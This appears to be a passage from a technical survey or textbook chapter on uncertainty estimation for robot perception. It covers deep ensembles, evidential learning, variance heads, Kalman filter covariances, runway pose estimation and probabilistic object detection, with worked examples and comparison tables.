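For the glass door, the squared bias is 16 and the variance is 0.02. The robot can calculate the variance from the estimates alone, but to calculate the bias it would need the true distance, which it does not have. Adding more networks makes the variance estimate more precise but does not reveal the bias, because even a hundred networks trained in the same way would probably also output about 10 m.

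This kind of bias is likely when all the networks learn from the same data. If the training set contains many open doorways and few glass doors, each network can learn that a door frame with a distant wall visible through it means open space. The labels can also cause this bias. Infrared depth sensors often record the surface behind clean glass, so networks that successfully learn from their measurements will agree on the same wrong distance. The spread of the estimates would match the typical error only if the true distance behaved like another estimate from the same ensemble, and for the glass door it clearly does not.

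The assumption can also fail when the estimates disagree but their average is correct. If the five estimates for the same door were 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 m, their average of 6 m would be right, but their spread would be 1.4 m. The robot would stop for a false alarm, although stopping would be reasonable because it has no way to detect that the errors cancel out.

Disagreement is more informative when errors come from a lack of training data. Kendall and Gal trained depth networks on a quarter, half and all of an outdoor dataset. As the training set grew, the typical error on test images from that dataset fell from 5.8 to 4.6 to 3.9 m, and the epistemic variance fell from 7.7 to 4.4 to 2.8. The aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5.

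When Kendall and Gal tested the networks on indoor images, the epistemic variance was higher than on outdoor images, as it should be for unfamiliar scenes. But training on all the outdoor images instead of a quarter of them cut the variance on indoor images by two-thirds, from 15.0 to 4.9. Kendall and Gal do not report the error on indoor images, so it is unclear whether the predictions improved to match. The 4.9 is also lower than the 7.7 that the network trained on a quarter of the images produced on familiar scenes, so a threshold chosen for one network may not work for another, even one with the same design.

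Kendall and Gal motivate their work with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which a driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggest that the system might have avoided the crash if it had assigned high uncertainty to this output. An ensemble would have helped only if some of its members had recognised the trailer. The members might well have disagreed if white trailers against a bright sky were rare in training, but all of them could have made the same mistake if the two surfaces looked the same in the camera image.

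The networks in an ensemble can be more accurate and still make predictions too similar to show how large their errors are. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compares an ensemble of ten separately trained networks with Monte Carlo dropout for predicting how a car's bumper beam deforms. The ensemble had the lower average error, 2.9% against 4.5%. But its error bands, which averaged 7.7 mm against 13.8 mm for dropout, contained less than half the share of true values they should have. The dropout network, which had learned its dropout rates from the data, achieved full coverage. This is one engineering simulation, not a test of robot vision, but it contradicts the common assumption that ensembles always give more reliable uncertainty estimates.

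### Evidential classifiers

Evidential networks produce an uncertainty score in a single run. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the final layer of a classifier with one that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ classes. The evidence defines a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. Its parameters are $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$, and their sum is the total strength $S$. The expected probability of class $k$ and the overall uncertainty $u$ are

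$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1)$$

With ten classes and no evidence, $S$ is 10, every class has a probability of 10%, and $u$ is 1. If the network outputs 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, $S$ rises to 50. The probability of that class becomes 82%, and $u$ falls to 0.2.

The score $u$ depends on the total evidence, not on how it is divided among the classes. If a network outputs nine units of evidence each for road, vehicle and pedestrian, all three classes have a probability of one-third, but $S$ is 30 and $u$ is only 0.1. With a threshold on $u$ alone, the robot would accept this output even though it favors no class. The robot would also need to check the probabilities.

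Training uses ordinary class labels, because nobody can label the correct amount of evidence. For an image with true label $y_k$, equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k-\hat{p}_k)^2 + \frac{\hat{p}_k(1-\hat{p}_k)}{S+1}\right]$$

The squared error is smaller when more of the evidence supports the correct class. The other term is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as total evidence grows. A separate penalty pushes evidence for incorrect classes towards zero. Sensoy and colleagues increased this penalty gradually over the first ten passes through the training data, because applying it in full from the start could make the network settle on complete uncertainty about difficult examples.

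In one demonstration, an ordinary network classified a handwritten 1 as a 2 with high confidence when the image was rotated between 60 and 100 degrees. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

### Evidential regression

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the idea to continuous quantities such as depth. Their network has four outputs, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which define a normal-inverse-gamma distribution. This is a joint distribution over the unknown mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the measurement:

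$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma,\ \sigma^2/\nu), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha,\beta)$$

The depth estimate and both kinds of uncertainty follow directly:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mu]=\gamma}_{\text{estimate}} \qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}}_{\text{aleatoric}} \qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The output $\nu$ acts like the number of imaginary measurements supporting the estimate. For example, if $\gamma$ is 10 m, $\alpha$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 0.18, the aleatoric variance is 0.09, which gives a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The epistemic standard deviation is then 0.1 m if $\nu$ is 9 and 0.6 m if $\nu$ is 0.25.

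The loss combines how well the distribution fits the true depth with a penalty on evidence for wrong estimates:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid \gamma,\nu,\alpha,\beta) + \lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$$

The designer chooses the constant $\lambda$. The network is overconfident without the penalty and overstates its uncertainty when the penalty is too large. Amini and colleagues list the need for this tuning as one of the method's main limitations.

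"Deep Evidential Regression" compares dropout, an ensemble and an evidential network on depth estimation, using more than 27,000 pairs of colour and depth images from indoor scenes for training. Calibration error, the gap between an interval's stated confidence and how often it contains the true depth, was 0.126 for dropout, 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.033 for the evidential network. On outdoor driving images, the evidential network's uncertainty increased about as clearly as that of the other methods.

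### What the evidential loss identifies

These results are surprising in light of later analysis. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, showed that the loss cannot determine all four outputs. After averaging over the unknown mean and variance, the probability of the true depth depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through the width

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\alpha\nu}}$$

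Different pairs of $\nu$ and $\beta$ can give the same width. With $\alpha = 2$, for example, $\nu = 1$ and $\beta = 1$ give a width of 1 m, and so do $\nu = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.18$. Both pairs fit the data equally well. The first gives aleatoric and epistemic standard deviations of 1 m each, while the second gives an aleatoric value of 0.43 m and an epistemic value of 1.35 m.

The penalty does not resolve this ambiguity, because it decreases with $\nu$ and so favours the second pair whatever the data contain. If training continued in this direction indefinitely, $\nu$ would approach zero and the formulas would attribute all the uncertainty to the model, even if the error came entirely from noisy images.

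Meinert and colleagues attribute the method's practical success to how training proceeds. The penalty reduces $\nu$ faster where the error is larger, so inputs that the network learns slowly end up with a smaller $\nu$ and a higher epistemic uncertainty.

They tested this on artificial data with a constant noise level of 3. Within the range of the training data, the formula for aleatoric uncertainty gave at most about 0.7, while the width $w$ came close to 3. They recommend using $w$ for aleatoric uncertainty and $1/\sqrt{\nu}$ as a relative indicator of epistemic uncertainty. A robot could still use that indicator to rank its outputs by reliability, but could not treat it as an error in metres to compare with a perception contract.

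Evidential classifiers have a related problem. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulate. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that common evidential losses instead train the network towards a fixed target that does not depend on the number of examples. For several widely used versions, the ideal output for an image $x$ follows from their theorem as

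$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{p(k \mid x)}{\lambda}, \qquad S = K + \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

Here $p(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ given the image, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the term that pulls the output towards complete uncertainty. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.01$, the ideal total strength is 110 and $u$ is 0.09 for every image of the kind used in training, whether the training set has a thousand images or a billion. The squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues leads to a different formula, but its target does not depend on the number of examples either.

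Real networks do not reach this ideal exactly, so their scores still vary between images. The loss does not directly constrain the network's output on unfamiliar images unless the designer adds examples of them to the training set. Away from the training data, the amount of evidence depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential methods are better understood as detectors of unusual input than as measures of uncertainty. If so, these methods, like other such detectors, could miss errors on familiar scenes.

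Training can also stall. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that evidential classifiers learn nothing from examples for which they output zero evidence. With the activation function that Sensoy and colleagues used, small changes to the weights leave that output at zero, so the training algorithm has no direction in which to adjust them. Uncertainty may therefore stay high even on training images.

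### Replies and repairs

Some users of evidential learning accept the proofs but defend the method as a useful approximation. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a paper on interpreting users' clicks, acknowledges that minimising the loss does not produce a correctly shaped distribution. It cites the argument that the method can still be a reasonable proxy for uncertainty, penalises overly narrow distributions and stops training early. Early stopping fits the analysis of Meinert and colleagues, since a score that depends on the course of training also depends on when training stops. The defence can justify the method for a task on which someone has tested it, but gives little reason to trust it on other tasks.

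Other researchers change what the network learns. One approach, which Shen and colleagues review, calculates the evidence for a class by multiplying the number of training examples in that class by an estimate of how common the new image's features are in it, so evidence falls towards zero for unfamiliar features. But an unfamiliar object with familiar features can still receive high evidence, as it can with a kernel taken from the network.

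Shen and colleagues propose measuring how much predictions vary between models trained on different resamples of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce that variation. The network outperformed existing evidential methods in their tests. The robot still runs the network only once per image, although training takes more computation. The network has the same limitation as the ensemble it imitates. If all the models place the glass door at 10 m, it learns to output low uncertainty there.

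Object detection is also difficult because most of an image is background. According to *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), Durasov and colleagues found that standard evidential losses make detectors underconfident about the objects they find. A robot using that confidence to predict errors would wrongly flag more correct detections.

### Comparison on driving images

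Landgraf and colleagues compared these methods directly on street scenes. They combined the encoder of SAM2, a large pre-trained segmentation model, with a new decoder that assigned each pixel to one of 19 classes. They trained on 2,875 images from the Cityscapes dataset and tested on 500 others, then on versions with heavy synthetic rain and fog. The methods were dropout, a sub-ensemble, an evidential network, and a single network run on flipped and rescaled copies of each image. As the simplest comparison, they used the entropy of one ordinary network's output, which requires no additional runs.

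They counted a pixel as uncertain if its entropy was above the median for that image. Converted into miss rates, meaning the share of wrongly classified pixels that did not exceed this threshold, the results were:

| Method | Clear | Rain | Fog | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 24% | 19% | 20% | 59 ms |
| Flipped and rescaled copies | 19% | 16% | 23% | 203 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 20% | 22% | 19% | 656 ms |
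| Sub-ensemble | 8% | 17% | 11% | 315 ms |
| Evidential network | 49% | 25% | 33% | 73 ms |

The sub-ensemble was clearly best on clear and foggy images, but in rain it beat the single network by only two percentage points. Dropout took 11 times as long as the single network, and did slightly better in clear weather and fog but worse in rain. The evidential network missed about half the errors on clear images, almost the same result as marking pixels at random, since the threshold always marks half of them.

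This contradicts Amini and colleagues' earlier finding that an evidential network was better calibrated than dropout or an ensemble. However, Amini and colleagues estimated depth with their own method, while Landgraf and colleagues adapted evidential classification to a pre-trained model. Landgraf and colleagues had to separate the class and evidence outputs because accuracy fell sharply when one decoder produced both. They also report entropy for every method, so their results may not apply to the score $K/S$. Still, the evidential method can perform at chance level on ordinary street scenes, so it needs testing on each new network before a robot relies on it.

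Calibration worsened in fog and rain, even where the ranking of pixels remained useful. For the sub-ensemble, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.65 percentage points on clear images, 4.8 in fog and 7.1 in rain. For the single network, it was 0.95 on clear images, 3.1 in fog and 5.1 in rain. Rain also reduced the single network's segmentation score, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, from 77% to 47%. A confidence threshold chosen in clear weather would therefore let through more errors than expected in bad weather, when most errors occur.

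The median threshold makes the miss rates look better than they would be on a robot in practice. It marks half of every image as uncertain, so if 10% of the pixels are wrong, at least 44% of the correct ones are marked too. Because the threshold adjusts to each image, it would mark as many pixels in a perfect segmentation as in a useless one. The experiment therefore measures how well a method finds the worst parts of an image. To decide whether to brake, a robot needs a fixed threshold that separates good images from bad ones. If that threshold were applied to spread and were loose enough to let the robot drive at all, the glass door would pass it.

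## Predicted variance as an error bound for pose and depth

Each network in a deep ensemble outputs a variance $\sigma^2$ along with its estimate, the mean $\mu$. A single depth or pose network can use the same extra output, called a variance head, to estimate the size of its own error. The head is heteroscedastic, meaning the variance can differ between inputs, and it needs only one run of the network. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, has the same units as the estimate, so a robot can use it to set a safety margin. In the earlier braking example, the network estimated that an obstacle was 1.3 m away when it was really 1 m away. With a predicted standard deviation of 0.15 m, a robot that subtracts three standard deviations would act on 0.85 m and brake in time.

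### Why the variance estimates the squared error

Engineers usually train the mean and variance together on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. For a true value $y$, and leaving out a constant, this loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The fraction makes a small variance costly when the error is large, and the logarithm makes a large variance costly everywhere. To find the best variance for a fixed mean, let $S$ be the average of $(y-\mu)^2$ over all the true values that can occur with the input $x$. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

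$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{S}{2\sigma^4} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma^2 = S = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]-\mu)^2}_{\text{bias squared}}$$

For example, if the expected squared error is 4 m², the average loss is 2.0 for a predicted variance of 1 m², 1.19 for 4 m², and 1.51 for 16 m².

The best variance is therefore the expected squared error at that input, which makes the head a learned error predictor. Researchers often call its output aleatoric uncertainty, but because of the bias term it also includes the network's own consistent mistakes. Suppose a network predicts a depth of 10 m for glass doors whose training labels are correct at 6 m. The best variance for such scenes is at least 16 m², whereas the five networks in the earlier ensemble example had a variance of 0.02 m². If the labels contain the same mistake, as infrared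 measurements can, the measured error is small and the head learns a small variance.

The derivation also assumes that errors in training are typical of errors in use. A network that has nearly memorised its training images makes only small errors on them, so a head trained on those errors will output variances that are too small for new images.

### Hard examples that the loss neglects

The same loss can make the estimates themselves worse. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, traced this to the gradient that corrects the mean:

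$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\mu} = \frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the error is 0.1 m on an easy image and 2 m on a hard one, and the predicted variances equal the squared errors, 0.01 and 4. The gradient is the error divided by the variance, so it is 10 for the easy image and 0.5 for the hard one, which gives the hard image one-twentieth of the easy image's influence. With an ordinary squared-error loss, the gradients would be 0.1 and 2, and the hard image would have 20 times as much influence as the easy one. The imbalance reinforces itself because a poorly fitted region gets a high variance, which reduces its influence and keeps the fit poor.

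Seitzer and colleagues showed this on a sine curve with almost no noise. A network trained on squared error fitted the curve after 100,000 updates, while one trained on the likelihood still had not fitted it after 10 million. In a simulated task of predicting how an object would slide, training on the likelihood gave some examples a high variance, so they had almost no effect on what the network learned. These were the most important examples because they captured non-trivial physical interactions.

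Kendall and Gal saw this weighting as an advantage because it lets a network discount mislabelled outliers. Seitzer and colleagues agree that it helps when the variance reflects real noise. But the loss treats noisy examples and merely difficult ones the same way.

Their remedy, the beta-weighted loss, multiplies each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes

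$$\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives the original loss, and setting $\beta=1$ trains the mean as squared error would. With $\beta=0.5$, the easy and hard images above both have a gradient of 1. The best variance for a fixed mean is still the expected squared error.

On the sliding task, $\beta=0.5$ cut the typical error by two-thirds. On NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, it reduced the typical depth error only from 0.385 to 0.379 m, and the log-likelihood worsened from −4.5 to −7.5, which means the predicted distributions described the true depths less well. A designer who needs the variance as a safety margin therefore has to check it separately, even if the estimates have improved.

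### From Kalman filters to learned depth

Roboticists were predicting measurement variances before deep networks became common, because state estimators need those variances. A Kalman filter combines a forecast of the robot's state with each new measurement. In one dimension, it gives the measurement a weight of $P/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the variance of the forecast and $R$ is the variance of the measurement. If both standard deviations are 1 m, the measurement gets half the weight. If the measurement's standard deviation rises to 3 m while the forecast's stays at 1 m, the measurement gets a tenth. A good variance estimate lets the robot rely less on a doubtful measurement without stopping or raising an alarm.

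Most filters used a fixed $R$, although cameras get worse in the dark and at high speed. Adaptive filters adjusted $R$ from recent errors, so they reacted only after the measurements had already deteriorated. Vega-Brown, Bachrach and colleagues (2013), in *CELLO*, predicted it in advance from features $\phi$ such as image brightness or vehicle speed. Their method averages past errors $e_i$ recorded under similar conditions:

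$$\hat{R}(\phi) = \frac{\sum_i k_i\, e_i e_i^\top}{\sum_i k_i}$$

The weight $k_i$ falls to zero as the features of example $i$ become less similar to $\phi$. The result is a covariance matrix, which describes the variance of each coordinate and how errors in different coordinates vary together. In a long corridor, for instance, a laser scanner can locate a robot precisely between the side walls but may reveal little about its position along the corridor.

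CELLO learns how much weight to give each feature by maximising the Gaussian likelihood. It leaves each example out of its own variance estimate so that the estimate doesn't just reproduce that example's known error. Vega-Brown and colleagues used up to 38 features and tested the method in simulation and on a small aircraft, where it improved the filter's estimates. In his thesis, Vega-Brown also applied it to visual odometry, which estimates a robot's motion from successive images.

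Training CELLO required knowing the robot's true state, so engineers had to collect data in a controlled environment. *CELLO-EM* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2013) removed that requirement. *Deep Inference for Covariance Estimation* (DICE), by Liu, Ok and colleagues, still required the true state but replaced CELLO's hand-chosen features with a deep network that predicts the covariance from raw sensor data.

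D3VO, a visual odometry system from 2020, followed Kendall and Gal's 2017 depth networks. It predicts depth, camera motion and each pixel's uncertainty, and gives uncertain pixels less weight when it refines the camera's path. That uncertainty is about the pixel's brightness, which can change between frames on shiny surfaces or moving objects, so it is not an error in metres.

Later work puts the learning inside the filter. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) trains one recurrent network to choose the filter's weights and another to estimate the resulting error covariance. *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) starts from covariances set by an engineer and learns only corrections to them, so before training it behaves like an ordinary filter.

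### Locating a runway

Some of the most detailed recent work on variance heads concerns landing aircraft by camera. The aircraft's computer has the surveyed coordinates of the runway's four corners. A network finds those corners, or keypoints, in the image, and a geometric solver calculates the camera position and orientation that would make them appear there.

The network in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) produces a coarse heat map for each corner. A soft-argmax operation converts the heat map's values to probabilities and averages the cell positions, weighted by those probabilities. In one dimension, if cell 3 has a probability of 0.7 and cell 4 has 0.3, the estimate is 3.3, so the result can be finer than the grid. But two equal peaks at cells 2 and 6 would give an estimate of 4, where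 there may be no corner. A separate layer calculates the variance from the image features rather than from the spread of the heat map, so that layer has to learn to recognise such cases.

Valentin and colleagues trained the system on LARD, a dataset of runway images, and tested it on 1,261 others. Each image was a 224-by-224-pixel crop containing the whole runway. Three standard networks had average errors of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels with soft-argmax, compared with 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 pixels with a conventional output layer. All ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop.

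Besides calibration, the team measured sharpness, or how narrow the predicted distributions are. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is well calibrated but not sharp. The smallest runway network was close to calibrated, with a typical standard deviation of about 1 pixel. It was slightly overconfident, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing every standard deviation by about 20%. The loss printed in their paper gives the logarithm twice its usual weight, so the variance that minimizes it would be half the expected squared error. If their code does the same, this could explain some of the overconfidence.

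These results apply to favourable conditions. Using crops assumes that another system has already found the runway. The team also split the images at random, so the test images probably show many of the runways used in training.

### From pixels to position

A pixel error matters to the aircraft only through its effect on the calculated position, and that effect depends on distance. Consider only the runway's width $w$. A camera with focal length $f$, expressed in pixels, sees it as $p = fw/d$ pixels wide at distance $d$, so a small error $\delta p$ changes the calculated distance by

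$$|\delta d| \approx \frac{d^2}{fw}\,|\delta p|$$

For a camera with a 25 mm lens and 3.4-micrometre pixels viewing a runway 50 m wide, a one-pixel error in the runway's width in the image changes the calculated distance by 2.7 m at 1 km and by 44 m at 4 km.

The full solver applies the same reasoning to all the corners and every component of the pose. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, compared three ways of propagating the errors. The fastest finds the best pose once, giving uncertain corners less weight, and then treats the projection as linear around that pose. If $J$ records how each pixel coordinate changes with each component of the pose, and $\Sigma_y$ is the covariance of the pixel errors, the pose covariance is

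$$\Sigma_\beta = (J^\top \Sigma_y^{-1} J)^{-1}$$

This took 0.4 milliseconds. The other two methods drew 100 to 500 possible poses and took 53 to 311 milliseconds. In 300 simulated cases with normally distributed, independent corner errors, all three methods were well calibrated and about equally sharp.

The agreement disappeared when the assumptions failed. Errors at different corners are sometimes correlated in real measurements, for example when all four estimates shift to the right together. When the simulation included correlated errors but the estimators assumed independence, all three gave narrower but overconfident distributions. The linear method also failed when a quarter of the errors came from a wider distribution than the rest.

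Errors can also persist from frame to frame. On a real approach, the correlation between successive errors fell below a third of its maximum only when Valentin and colleagues spaced measurements a second apart. A Kalman filter treating one second's 30 frames as independent would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of about 5.5, even though the frames largely repeated the same error. With measurements one second apart, filtering roughly halved the width of the distributions. Each position coordinate remained calibrated on its own, but the three together did not.

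### Adding variance to a finished network

Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, add variance heads to a trained network without changing its estimates. They use YOLO-Pose, a family of fast networks that find objects and their keypoints in a single pass. An aviation company may already have validated such a network, and any change to its outputs could mean repeating that work. Freezing the network also prevents the problem Seitzer and colleagues found, because the likelihood loss can no longer affect the mean.

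The new heads take the network's internal features as input and output a two-by-two covariance matrix for each keypoint, which describes an ellipse around the estimate. They add between 4% and 16% to the computation. Training gives more weight to examples the detector is confident about, because the system discards low-confidence detections in use. It also gives extra weight to small objects, which matters because a runway grows in the image throughout the approach.

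Errors were smaller on the training images than in use, so Klushyn and colleagues used held-out images to rescale the predicted covariances. They first assumed a normal distribution, then a Student-t distribution, which allows more frequent large errors. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled human joints, the average gap between stated and observed coverage was 5.5 to 6.6 percentage points with the normal distribution and 0.2 to 0.6 points with the Student-t.

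They attribute the large errors partly to the loss that trained the original network. For an error of $r$, measured relative to the size of the object and the tolerance for that joint, the gradient is proportional to $r e^{-r^2/2}$. This expression equals 0.61 when $r = 1$ and 0.0013 when $r = 4$. Training therefore does little to correct a keypoint that is far from its true position, such as a left ankle placed on the right leg.

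The covariances were useful for ranking keypoints by reliability. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, ranking by covariance scored 0.935 for the smaller of two YOLO-NAS networks. Ranking by the network's existing visibility score reached 0.913 and a random ranking 0.791, so most of the information was already available without the new heads. The test included only people whom the detector had found with reasonable accuracy. When a detector misses an object, it produces no keypoints and therefore no variances.

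Klushyn and colleagues then applied the method to an internal Airbus landing dataset. The normal distribution fitted much better there than on COCO, probably because runways vary less in shape and visibility than people do. The calculated aircraft positions were less well calibrated than the keypoints. The linear approximation becomes inaccurate at long range, and the calculation treats the camera's focal length and mounting angle as exact, so the covariance doesn't include errors in them.

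### Why a multiple of the standard deviation is not a guarantee

Even a perfectly accurate variance does not determine how often large errors occur. The long-tailed noise in Valentin and colleagues' 2024 simulation illustrates this. Three-quarters of the errors come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, and the rest from one with a standard deviation of 3. The overall standard deviation is 1.73 pixels. A normal distribution with the same standard deviation gives very different probabilities for large errors:

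| Error exceeds | Normal distribution | Long-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 32% | 20% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 2.1% |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The margin is too wide for most images and far too narrow for the worst ones, and the discrepancy grows as the required risk gets smaller. Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution. If the variance is correct, the error exceeds $k$ standard deviations with probability at most $1/k^2$. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 1 in 100,000 would require a $k$ of 316, which is too large for a useful safety margin. Conformal prediction instead sets $k$ from errors on held-out images, but those images must resemble what the robot will encounter.

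The predicted variance describes errors in locating the feature the network has chosen, and it can be small even when the network has chosen the wrong one. In one of Valentin and colleagues' runway images, the network mistook something else for the far end of the runway and placed it 184 m too close. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) treats such mistakes as separate faults and calculates error bounds that allow for undetected ones. Satellite navigation has historical data on fault rates, but keypoint networks have no equivalent. The paper's simulations assume a fault probability of 1 in 10,000 for each corner. With four corners, the probability of at least one fault is about 40 times the total risk of 1 in 100,000 that the paper allows, so a bound that covers only ordinary noise would leave out most of the danger.

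A geometric check can detect some of these faults, because no possible aircraft position fits three correct corners and one that is badly wrong. But four corners provide only eight coordinates for six unknowns, which leaves little redundancy. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) also notes that corners can be hidden or leave the image during the final approach. With three corners, the solver can fit a pose exactly even if one corner is wrong.

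A variance head can also be unreliable on unfamiliar images because, as with an evidential network, training does not constrain its output on them. Klushyn and colleagues tested their landing system on an approach to Charlotte airport in fog, which differed from its training data. The system failed in several frames, and the predicted covariances did not consistently increase. A Kalman filter that received those covariances would give the wrong positions too much weight when the aircraft needed to rely on its other sensors.

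## Spatial uncertainty in object detection

A landing system looks for the same four runway corners in every image, so it can output a variance for each corner. An object detector produces a variable number of boxes, each with a class such as car or pedestrian. It can put a box in the wrong place, draw one around nothing, or miss an object.

In *Probabilistic Object Detection*, Hall, Dayoub and colleagues (2018) defined what a detector should output to express its uncertainty. For each object, the detector gives a probability for every class and a box whose top-left and bottom-right corners are normal distributions, each with a mean and a covariance. These distributions determine the probability that the box contains a given pixel. If the left edge has a standard deviation of 10 pixels, a pixel halfway up the box and 10 pixels outside the edge's mean position has a 16% chance of being in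 the box, and a pixel 10 pixels inside that position has an 84% chance.

### Where the covariance comes from

Most detectors first produce many overlapping candidate boxes for each object. A step called non-maximum suppression then keeps the candidate with the highest confidence and discards the others that overlap it.

The most direct way to get a covariance is to train a head that outputs one for every candidate box, usually with the same likelihood loss as a pose network. A box has four coordinates, so the full covariance matrix has ten distinct entries. Many detectors predict only the four variances and so ignore that the left and right edges often shift together.

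Another method is to cluster boxes and measure their spread. Hall and colleagues ran a detector 20 times with dropout, grouped boxes of the same class that overlapped by at least 0.7, and calculated the mean and covariance of each group's corners. They also tried a version that needs less computation, which runs the network once and clusters each surviving box with the candidates it suppressed.

Harakeh, Smart and Waslander (2019), in *BayesOD*, replaced suppression with Bayesian merging, which treats the candidates in a cluster as separate measurements of one object. If candidate $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$, the merged box has

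$$\Sigma = \left(\sum_i \Sigma_i^{-1}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \Sigma \sum_i \Sigma_i^{-1}\mu_i$$

Four candidates, each with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, merge into a box with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The formula assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, which is doubtful because the candidates all come from the same image and network. If a shadow shifts all four boxes in the same way, merging halves the stated uncertainty without reducing the error.

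### Scoring a probabilistic box

The usual accuracy score for detectors, mean average precision, ignores the covariance. Hall and colleagues therefore proposed probability-based detection quality (PDQ). For an object that covers $n$ pixels, it starts from two losses:

$$L_{FG} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{object}} \ln P, \qquad L_{BG} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{outside}} \ln(1-P)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the box contains a pixel. The first sum covers the object's pixels, and the second covers pixels that the detection includes but the true box does not. The spatial quality is $Q_S = e^{-(L_{FG}+L_{BG})}$, and the label quality $Q_L$ is the probability assigned to the correct class. The quality of a matched pair is their geometric mean, $q=\sqrt{Q_S Q_L}$. An algorithm pairs detections with objects so that the total is as high as possible, and then

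$$\mathrm{PDQ} = \frac{\sum q}{\text{matches} + \text{misses} + \text{false detections}}$$

Suppose an object fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels, and the detector places its box two pixels too far to the right. The box misses 20 object pixels and includes 20 background pixels. Its intersection over union with the true box is 80/120, or 0.67, so most applications would accept it.

For an ordinary box, Hall and colleagues set $P$ to almost 1 inside and $10^{-14}$ outside. Each of the 40 wrong pixels adds 32.2 to the sums, so both losses are 6.4 and $Q_S$ is 0.0000025. With a 90% probability for the correct class, $q$ is 0.0015. If the detector had given those 40 pixels a probability of 0.5, both losses would be 0.14, $Q_S$ would be 0.76 and $q$ would be 0.83. If the image also contained one missed object and one false detection, its PDQ would be 0.83/3, or 0.28.

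On 5,000 everyday photographs from COCO, ordinary detectors had an average spatial quality of only 5% to 18%. Adding dropout and clustering to one of them, SSD, raised its spatial quality from 10% to 40% and its PDQ from 3.9% to 12.8%, while its mean average precision barely changed.

*Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* (Harakeh and Waslander, 2021) showed that PDQ's spatial quality is not a proper scoring rule, meaning that it does not always give the true distribution the best expected score. Among boxes with the same covariance, one 15 pixels too small on every side scored 51.9%, while one 14 pixels too large scored 50.0%, despite its smaller error. Entrants in a 2019 challenge also found that they could raise their PDQ by setting the top class's probability to 1 and the others to 0. One entry, *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object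 Detection* (2019), acknowledges that its adjustments for the score are not meant to solve the underlying problem.

### Comparing the methods

In *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020) added each method to the same detector, RetinaNet. They trained it on about 70,000 driving images from the BDD100K dataset and tested it on other images from the same dataset. The box loss in the table is the negative log-likelihood of the true box, so lower is better.

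| Method | PDQ | Box loss | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified detector | – | – | 22.0 |
| Clustering candidates from one run | 18.4% | 2,422 | 15.2 |
| Clustering dropout samples | 18.2% | 2,807 | 2.5 |
| Trained head | 33.3% | 15.3 | 15.0 |
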